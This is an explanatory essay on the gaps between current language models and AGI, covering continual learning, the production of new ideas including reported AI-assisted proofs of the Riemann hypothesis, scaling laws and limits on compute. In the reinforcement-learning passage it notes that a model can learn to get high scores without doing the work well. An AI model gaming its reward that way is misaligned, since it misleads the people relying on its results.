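Astra loses whatever it learns in a game when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes. Updating its weights could preserve what it learned, but further training can damage skills the network already has, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and found that learning the second set of sums destroyed its ability to do the first.

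A model with two weights shows how training on a new example can erase what a model learned from an old one. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights equal to 1. The model has already learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1. It now has to learn that (1, 1) should give 0, but it gives 2. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers them equally until each is 0. The model then gives the right answer for (1, 1), but it also gives 0 for (1, 0), which is wrong. Weights of 1 and −1 would fit both examples, and training on the two together would have found them. Training on the new example alone did not, because it didn't count errors on the old one.

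Mixing old material with the new is therefore the standard remedy. It works well but makes every update larger and slower. Long training on one task after another can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta reported in 2024 that a standard network's accuracy on newly learned image tasks fell from 89% on an early one to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same accuracy as a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented the decline.

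Companies have other reasons to keep a released model's weights fixed. One set of weights serves millions of customers, so something the model learns from one customer might appear in its answers to another. If the weights changed daily, the model in use would also differ from the one the safety team tested. And raw records of a day's work are poor training data until a person or program works out which parts went well.

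### Context, notes and retrieval

Developers have instead given models several substitutes for lasting learning.

| Method | Where the new information sits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | In the text of the current session | The space runs out, and the text disappears at the end |
| Written notes | In files that the model can reopen | The model has to know what to write and when to look |
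| Retrieval | In a database that software searches for relevant passages | The search may miss what matters, and the model reads each passage as if for the first time |
| Further training | In the weights | It costs more, and it may damage other skills |

A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. An employee who reads and hears 25,000 words in a working day would fill it in six weeks. Summarizing earlier text makes room for more but loses detail, and people can't always predict which details they will need.

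*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does not count these substitutes as memory. The paper, whose 33 authors include Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. One of these, long-term memory storage, is the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it. For instance, a system has to recall the gist of a story later, or keep applying a correction without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this ability, although their total scores were 27% and 57%. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), both models failed all three of its parts, which cover links between items, memory for stories and events, and exact recall.

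Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with no lasting memory would still get 90% if it scored perfectly on everything else, and Reynolds doubts that it should be called generally intelligent. The objection seems right, because people use memory to improve their other abilities. For the same reason, a successful method of lasting learning might raise several of the other scores at once.

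### The case that this is the main gap

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, made the best-known version of the argument in the 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help with jobs such as editing transcripts. They did the work tolerably well but never improved, whereas a human assistant who was less useful on the first day would have been far more useful after six months. Patel compares giving LLMs written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next pupil a description of it, which would not teach anybody to play, however long the description was.

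Sutton went further in an interview with Patel that autumn. He argued that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns to predict what will happen and corrects itself when it is wrong. In ordinary use, an LLM has no goal in the world that could make one outcome better than another, and an unexpected outcome doesn't change its weights. Sutton therefore wants systems that learn from their own experience throughout their lives, and he thinks LLMs are the wrong foundation for them.

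Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that LLMs lack a way to keep learning after training, but he expects researchers to add one to existing models. He compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of things read long ago and its context window to working memory. People seem to move the day's experience from working memory into long-term memory, perhaps during sleep, and LLMs have no equivalent process. Karpathy expects adding one to take years of work.

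Patel's argument is the hardest to answer because any employer can observe the problem it describes. It shows that current products lack an ability, but by itself it gives little reason to think that current methods can't produce that ability. To support that conclusion, sceptics need to explain what about the methods would prevent it.

### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like learning algorithms, offered one in March 2026 in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. LLMs begin by imitating human writing, and people are continual learners, so one might hope that a good enough imitation would keep learning too. Byrnes argues that it can't:

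1. When people study a subject for months, the connections in their brains change, and each change builds on earlier ones.
2. A network that imitates such a person has fixed weights while it runs. It has to reproduce with its temporary activity what the person achieved through a long series of lasting changes.
3. That activity passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, and a subject whose ideas build on one another needs more consecutive steps than that.
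4. Written notes don't help, because the network reads them with the same weights. If it can't understand the textbook, it won't understand its own notes on the textbook either.
5. So imitation doesn't produce a continual learner. A system that does keep learning owes it to some other algorithm that changes its weights.

Byrnes illustrates this with an LLM whose developers have removed all linear algebra from its training text. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer. A person new to the subject could learn to answer them in weeks or months. Byrnes predicts that the LLM never would, because eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, and the model would have to work out the whole chain of concepts again for each token it writes.

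The fourth step is the weakest. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems on chains of thought show that a transformer that writes out enough steps is not bound by the limit on depth. Byrnes grants that an LLM could in principle carry out any computation this way, by following instructions it doesn't understand, but he thinks no real model would come to understand a subject by doing so. One commenter on the essay replied that a model could write an explanation of matrices in terms it already understands. Its early layers could then process the idea quickly, leaving the later layers free for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that help. Byrnes answers that good textbooks already contain such explanations. The commenter accepted that current models would fail the test, and disagreed only about whether further scaling would change that.

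Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The nearest evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar ARC game in a shorthand it invented and used it to plan later moves. This small case of a model building on concepts it formed after training counts against the strongest reading of the fourth step, but the games have far fewer layers of ideas than linear algebra.

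Even if every step of Byrnes's argument holds, it shows only that imitation alone does not produce continual learning. Byrnes leaves open whether a program that repeatedly gathers new material and trains an LLM on it would work, so an engineer could accept the argument and still try to build one.

### Notes, retraining and reinforcement

Some researchers think notes and long contexts will be enough for most work. The ARC results support this view, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces most of Sol's poor performance to its memory settings. But those results cover single games, and Patel's complaint is about learning over months. Notes will probably work well for facts, such as which clients want paper invoices, and less well for judgement that the model can't put into words.

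Another reply is that AI companies do update their models' weights, but in large batches. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 between the spring and the end of 2026. An accountant who learned nothing on the job but came back from a course every few months knowing much more would still be valuable. Retraining can also pool lessons from thousands of copies, which no human worker can do. On this view, lasting learning has depended on cost and demand. Since 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accept. This is continual learning in a working product, although the model learns only one narrow skill and the updates are the same for all users. General retraining doesn't teach a model a particular firm's habits, so a firm that wants this has to arrange and pay for its own retraining.

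Reinforcement learning also makes it less accurate to describe LLMs as imitators. R1-Zero learned to reason from scores on its own attempts, without human examples to copy. This answers part of Sutton's complaint, because the model had a goal and changed when it failed to reach it. Byrnes regards the claim about imitation as separate from how later training works, so in his view R1-Zero doesn't answer it. Training on scores also usually stops when the model is released. Continuing it would require a reliable way to score ordinary work, which is difficult because success may take months to show and a model can learn to get high scores without doing the work well.

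### Methods of 2026

Several groups have tried this year to put new knowledge into the weights of a finished model. Researchers at Georgia Tech wrote 41 scenarios of invented events set in 2030 to 2035, so that no model could have read about them. Their method, Synapse, has a second language model turn the events into news articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers, and then trains the original model on these. Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 then answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% using one of the best earlier methods, and Gemma 3 answered 79.07%, compared with 53.73%. Synapse's advantage was largest on questions that required linking several events. The updated models were worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which a database search still worked better.

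Google researchers proposed something close to what Karpathy described. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a model that holds new information in short-term memory while it works, then enters a "sleep" phase in which it stops taking input. During this phase it trains newly added modules on the contents of its short-term memory and practises on material it has generated itself. To avoid forgetting, the new knowledge goes into the extra modules so that the old weights can stay as they are. In February, the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to make learning faster by training a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of additional weights for an LLM, with no separate round of training. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning.

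In November, a team from six American universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights. The model could see its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and test each edit before submitting it. In the best result, its score on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). That month, MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on another mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit that small more likely brought out an ability the model already had than taught it much mathematics.

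These methods use familiar parts, such as invented practice material, add-on modules and graded attempts, so continual learning seems less likely to need an unknown idea than it did when Patel wrote. None of them yet does what Patel's assistant does. In the November experiment, the model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions reported under the main procedure and withdrew in the other five. Every session started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier improvement.

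## Producing new ideas

A system that kept everything it learned on the job might still learn only what other people already knew. Many sceptics think this is true of LLMs, which they say recombine what is in their training data and cannot form new concepts. The more careful versions of this claim are about an everyday ability, since ordinary people constantly form concepts that are new to them. The claim would still matter if, as Chen and colleagues argue, an AGI need not revolutionise a science.

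### Concepts that do not change shape

Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, grants that LLMs can combine their concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions, within some range. But he thinks these concepts are partial and don't grow or change when a new context requires it. A child who learns multiplication as repeated addition can work out 3 × 4 but can't make sense of ½ × ½ without rebuilding the concept. He thinks further training gives an LLM additional partial concepts, mostly ones already present in the data. He expects the same of an LLM that trains continually, so this objection is separate from the one about fixed weights.

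Benson-Tilsen also thinks conversation misleads us about what LLMs understand. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that she has a feel for its objects. She could recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, or say which facts would still hold if one property changed. He calls this a "broken inference" when applied to LLMs, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples, and a model can learn to produce sensible sentences about a subject without acquiring a feel for it.

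In the written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen distinguishes forming an idea for oneself from being the first to have it. He says children work out what a chair is largely on their own and attach the word later. An idea can therefore count as evidence if it is new to the system, even if people have had it for centuries. His opponent replies that LLMs can already infer things not stated in their training data. In one experiment, LLMs trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code.

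Benson-Tilsen proposes removing all mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether the model comes up with the concept. Angular momentum measures how much rotation a body has. It stays constant unless something twists the body, which is why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. It is hard to decide what else to delete. Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times is conservation of angular momentum in another form, so a model that had read it would already have most of the idea. If the developers also deleted all of astronomy and mechanics, the model's failure to come up with the concept would prove little.

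Hassabis has proposed a harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915. In 1911 he had calculated how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, but he got half the right angle because he did not yet treat space as curved. By then, mathematicians had worked out the geometry he needed, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

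To pass, the system would have to do more than explain Mercury's orbit, which the astronomer Asaph Hall did in 1894 by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. It would have to find a much deeper idea and recognise that this idea was better than Hall's. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train an LLM. Both tests remain thought experiments.

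### Hyperpolation

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) defines mathematically what it means to go beyond the data. Suppose we know the temperature at several points *x*ᵢ and want to estimate it at a new point *x*. The definition depends on whether *x* is a weighted sum of the known points, with weights that add up to 1. For example, if the known points are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) on a straight road, these sums give every point on the line through them.

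| Kind of generalisation | Weights that give the new point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | All between 0 and 1 | (4, 0), with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Extrapolation | At least one is negative | (15, 0), with weights −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Hyperpolation | None exist | (4, 3), in the field beside the road |

Ord shows that we can sometimes learn about the field from measurements on the road. Suppose the measurements along a line fit the formula cos √(*x*² + 400). The seemingly arbitrary 400 is 20², and replacing the 20 with a second variable gives cos √(*x*² + *y*²). This formula depends only on the distance from a centre, so it describes rings like those around a pebble dropped in a pond. The original curve is a straight cut through the rings, 20 units from the centre. The whole pattern has a simpler formula than the cut, which is a reason to believe the pattern is real.

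Ord suggested that poor hyperpolation was a large part of what limited the creativity of generative AI. Part of his evidence, in 2024, was that such models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. But the definition is hard to apply to them. A colour photograph of a million pixels is a point in a space of three million dimensions. A million such photographs span fewer than a million of those dimensions, so almost any new photograph would count as hyperpolation. Ord therefore assumes that real data lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, and asks whether a model can leave that surface. However, nobody knows exactly where the surface lies for human writing.

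Ord's account of evolution is easier to apply. To get from single cells to eyes and wings, evolution needed a way to specify something unlike any earlier organism, which mutation provided, and a way to find out whether it was any good, which survival provided. A process with no understanding can therefore go far beyond its starting material if something tests the results, as a proof checker can in mathematics.

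### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, and the square root of a trillion is a million.

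Many mathematicians expected a proof to need new concepts. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March 2026 that it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Thirty-five days before the proof appeared, he said the problem needed "something beyond current AI", according to the blog thezvi.

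On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that lets the error in estimating the number of primes up to a given number grow faster than that number's square root. Human experts then worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that it combined many things people had "toyed with" but never put together, Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports.

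Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the full hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks. Their proof descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method limits how many points of a certain kind there can be. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every point to be counted, and make each zero a repeated one. For example, (*x* − 1)³ has a triple zero at *x* = 1.
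2. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats.
3. If each of *N* points is a zero repeated *m* times, then *mN* is at most *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. With a degree of 100 and zeros repeated five times, there can be at most 20 points.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no good counterpart of differentiation. Alpöge says he combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the corresponding setting for whole numbers. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift in a chain imitates a further repetition of a zero.

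Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to make the chain about √*X* links long when counting the primes up to *X*. He says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

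Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Lean cannot check that the theorem in the file correctly states the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to do that. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof.

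Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the five main theorems depend only on three standard axioms.

Alpöge conceded that much of the code was unnecessary when he explained that his talk of a 250,000-page written version had been a joke (Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines (Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

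### What the results refute

These results refute the claim that LLMs can't produce anything new, and the Riemann proof is not the only example. In October OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to a problem, and the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper in which Claude constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

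Everything in the Riemann proof follows from a few axioms, and in that sense a sceptic can still call all of this recombination, but the same is true of proofs by people. Benson-Tilsen's opponent had suggested that LLMs might approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of what people already know. In mathematics, this includes a great deal that nobody had managed to find.

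Benson-Tilsen's claim is about concepts, so new theorems count against it only if they needed new concepts. The Riemann proof probably did. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the proof's basic argument in 15 steps. He found a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves, which fits Tao's prediction of a new connection. One central idea is to construct objects that are too highly divisible for their size, much as a whole number divisible by 1,024 but smaller in size than 1,024 has to be zero. Hindustan Times reports that James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was new theory and how much used existing techniques.

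It is also hard to know how much credit belongs to Alpöge. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. That makes the Unique Games proof better evidence against Benson-Tilsen. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This is hard to reconcile with the view that an LLM's concepts can't be adapted to new problems, though we don't yet know whether other mathematicians will find the construction useful elsewhere.

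Ord's evidence from 2024 no longer holds, but his idea is harder to test. Keating's description of the quasi-Riemann proof sounds like interpolation between things people had already tried, while Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof sounds more like hyperpolation.

### Explaining and choosing questions

Some critics now think the missing ability is explanation. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said soon afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

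This was a fair complaint about 17 million lines of code. Explaining is part of a mathematician's job, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note read as if an insane person had written it. But the complaint is quickly getting weaker. Rubinstein published his explanation within days, with help from Claude and other models. A proof that people don't yet understand may also contain a new concept.

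Another narrower claim is that people still choose the questions. All the famous results above answer questions that people had posed, but there is at least one small exception. When Anthropic asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis in August, Claude failed but proved a different new result along the way. It then offered to write a paper about the result and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. This falls short of posing a question that occupies mathematicians for 167 years, but hardly any mathematicians have done that either.

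### Work that no program can check

A more defensible sceptical claim is that LLMs find new ideas only where a computer can check the answer. A proof checker lets a system try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures. Scientific American reported that in September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can predict infinite speeds. According to ENTER.CO, work on part of that problem cost $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems running in parallel. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the Riemann proof to Move 37, which astonished Go experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The comparison supports the sceptics, because a computer can also determine who has won a game of Go.

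Benson-Tilsen named easy scoring as one of three conditions in 2023, so he didn't add this restriction after the fact. The other two conditions have held up less well, since the Riemann proof took weeks and nobody could have given Claude an example of how to do it.

The most convincing evidence against the narrower claim would be a concept that an AI introduced in a field with no automatic checker, and that specialists adopted because it helped them in their own work. As of December 2026, there is no clear case of this. That is weak evidence that current methods can't produce such a concept, because specialists can be slow to adopt even very good ideas. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900.

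Researchers can get an answer sooner by asking experts to judge ideas without knowing where they came from. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, experts rated an LLM's ideas for research on language processing as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, without being told whether a person or an LLM had proposed it. Reviewers then lowered their scores for the LLM's ideas much more than for the human ones. The model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment would be well worth repeating with them.

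Other recent evidence is encouraging for current methods but comes from tasks with a score. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the rules of unfamiliar games, and Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. Hassabis's test would go further. The examiners would know the right theory, but the system would have no way to check its own, because astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight until the eclipse of 1919.

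## Whether more computing power and data can replace missing ideas

Many of the gaps that sceptics listed closed as developers trained larger models for longer. If that continues, enough computing power and data may also produce lasting learning and causal reasoning, without anyone having to discover them as separate ideas. Anyone who believes this rejects the premise that scaling up current methods will not produce these abilities.

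### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling has a predictable effect on prediction error. A scaling law relates the average penalty per token in pre-training, *L*, to the computing power that goes into training, *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *a* × *C*⁻ᵅ

*L*∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible error, and α determines how fast it falls. Researchers fit these numbers to past training runs, so the law describes a pattern in those runs and could stop holding.

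Suppose α is 0.05, about what OpenAI researchers found for computing power in 2020. Ten times the computing power then lowers the reducible error by only 11%. Halving that error takes 2²⁰ times the computing power, or about a millionfold increase. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026, reports that training compute grows more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, a millionfold increase takes ten years. Better algorithms also make the same computing power about three times as effective each year, which would shorten the time to under six years. But better algorithms are new ideas, even if most are small, so the shorter estimate doesn't measure scaling alone.

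The exponent also depends on where the floor is. A fall in a model's error from 0.99 to 0.76 removes 23% of the reducible error if the floor is zero, but 47% if the floor is 0.5. A 2022 analysis by DeepMind researchers, who estimated the floor separately, implies an exponent of about 0.15. At that exponent, halving the reducible error takes only about a hundred times the computing power. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the lowest achievable value is unknown.

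### Why small changes in error can matter so much

Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model can get much better or worse at the few hard ones while its average error barely changes. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum. A model that raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 90% goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but its average error over the hundred tokens falls by only 0.022.

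Small differences in average error also compound over a long text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote in November 2026, gives an average error of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main test set, and below 0.8 for its latest models. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If the error is measured in natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the right token about 26% more probable on average. Over 100 tokens, that makes the right sequence about ten billion times more probable.

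Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. The law therefore gives no direct reason either to expect lasting learning from the next large model or to rule it out.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, the same amount as in the example of the sum. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues from these figures that pretraining is still producing gains. The figures are weaker evidence that computing power alone is enough, because error also falls when researchers improve the method. OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in both research and computing power. The test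 set is also small, and Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the idea of hyperpolation, suspects that the shape of the error curve comes from how OpenAI measured the error.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computing power is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. He says researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress later levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning.

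Sutton's examples include chess, where programs built on human understanding of the game did worse than the massive search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover them for itself.

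In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen rejects the common conclusion from Sutton's lesson that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. The lesson favours general methods that make use of more computation, but somebody still has to find those methods, and the lesson doesn't imply that we already have all the ones we need. Benson-Tilsen is right about the logic, and Sutton's later criticism of LLMs shows that he doesn't think his lesson recommends scaling them.

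Sutton's lesson counts against sceptics who want to build in rules of grammar or innate knowledge of objects, since this resembles the approach that lost in his examples. Sceptics who think AGI needs a better general way of learning can accept all of it.

### Growing inputs and the chance of AGI each year

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, argues, without assuming that any particular method will work, that the chance of reaching AGI in any given year is now unusually high. In an interview that Benson-Tilsen quotes, he says the computing power used for machine learning has been growing four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so we are moving quickly through the range of amounts that AGI might need.

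Suppose AGI needs between one and 10¹² times the computing power of the largest training run so far, with every power of ten equally likely. Fourfold annual growth covers 0.6 powers of ten, or 5% of the range, each year. Growth of 50% a year would cover only about 1.5%. So the argument also implies that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year will drop if growth slows before it arrives.

Benson-Tilsen accepts the reasoning if every necessary input is growing fast, but thinks one input, original thought about intelligence, is growing slowly. Many new researchers have similar ideas and spend their time enlarging or applying existing methods. Some insights also have to come before others, so hiring more people can't make them arrive much sooner. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, but nobody knows how many of them were doing original thinking about intelligence,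 so headcounts can't show how fast it is growing.

AI systems could now supply some of that thinking. In mid-2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already made 82 documented improvements. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and many of the models' ideas weren't very original, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The mathematical results of that autumn give some reason to expect later models to be more original.

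### The brain and evolution as yardsticks

People have looked to biology to estimate how much computation general intelligence might need. A common but very uncertain estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so by that estimate learning to be a capable adult takes about 10²⁴ operations. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times as many.

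GPT-4 was not AGI, so if the estimate is roughly right, a brain's worth of computation is not enough with the methods of 2023. Sceptics of scaling can fairly take this as evidence that people have a better way of learning, though its defenders can reply that less efficient methods may still succeed with far more computation.

An estimate based on evolution is much higher, because evolution had to find that way of learning. Ajeya Cotra estimated in a 2020 report that this took about 10⁴¹ operations, some 5 × 10¹⁵ times as many as GPT-4's training. Even if training computation grew fourfold a year, it would take about 26 years from GPT-4 to reach that figure. Shulman argues that with enough computing power we could eventually find AGI by running a very large artificial evolution.

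Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but expects the first attempts to produce nothing interesting, because setting up a world in which intelligence evolves is a hard conceptual problem. Shortcuts that save computation might remove whatever made natural evolution inventive. Evolution also needs many generations, one after another. The evolutionary estimate therefore makes it plausible that computation could in principle replace understanding, but gives little reason to expect this soon.

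### Text, chips and money

Pre-training needs text as well as computing power. DeepMind found in 2022 that developers get the best results by increasing the size of the model and the amount of text in equal proportion, so text has to grow with the square root of computing power. A millionfold increase in computing power would then need a thousand times as much text, which is 10¹⁶ tokens if we start from LeCun's figure of 10¹³. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or about a thirtieth of that amount.

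Developers can get around part of this shortage by having a model attempt problems with checkable answers and training the next model on the correct solutions. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data problem. That seems right for mathematics and programming. But for work that no program can check, the next model may be trained on mistakes that nobody removed.

Money is a less immediate limit. 80,000 Hours expects that by about 2028 a company could train a model with a thousand times GPT-4's computing power for around $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, more than the Manhattan Project.

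Chips may run short sooner. AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, so AI's share can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML's output might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take 34 years, compared with ten years at fourfold annual growth. Electricity is another constraint, because a tenfold increase between 2028 and 2030 could require 40% or more of the US supply.

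### The low return on reinforcement learning

In 2025, Ord made a different case against scaling, based on how much developers gain from the computing power they use. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, it may write 10,000 tokens and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right. That feedback carries at most one bit of information, and an average of about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds only 1% of the time.

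Ord also found, from OpenAI's published results for o1, that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improved the model about as much as letting it think for 100 times as long. He estimated that matching the gain between successive GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Developers had made rapid progress because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, for example, spent only about $1 million on this part of R1's training. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning made up most of training compute by October 2026, so it can no longer grow faster than the total.

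The calculation of bits shows that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power for each bit it learns, but one bit about whether a long argument works can be far more useful than thousands of bits about which synonym a writer chose. Progress in mathematics has also been faster than diminishing returns would suggest. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. Models could solve nearly all of the problems by September. Ord's argument still implies that gains from reinforcement learning should slow at about this point, unless something else takes over.

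### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
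2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

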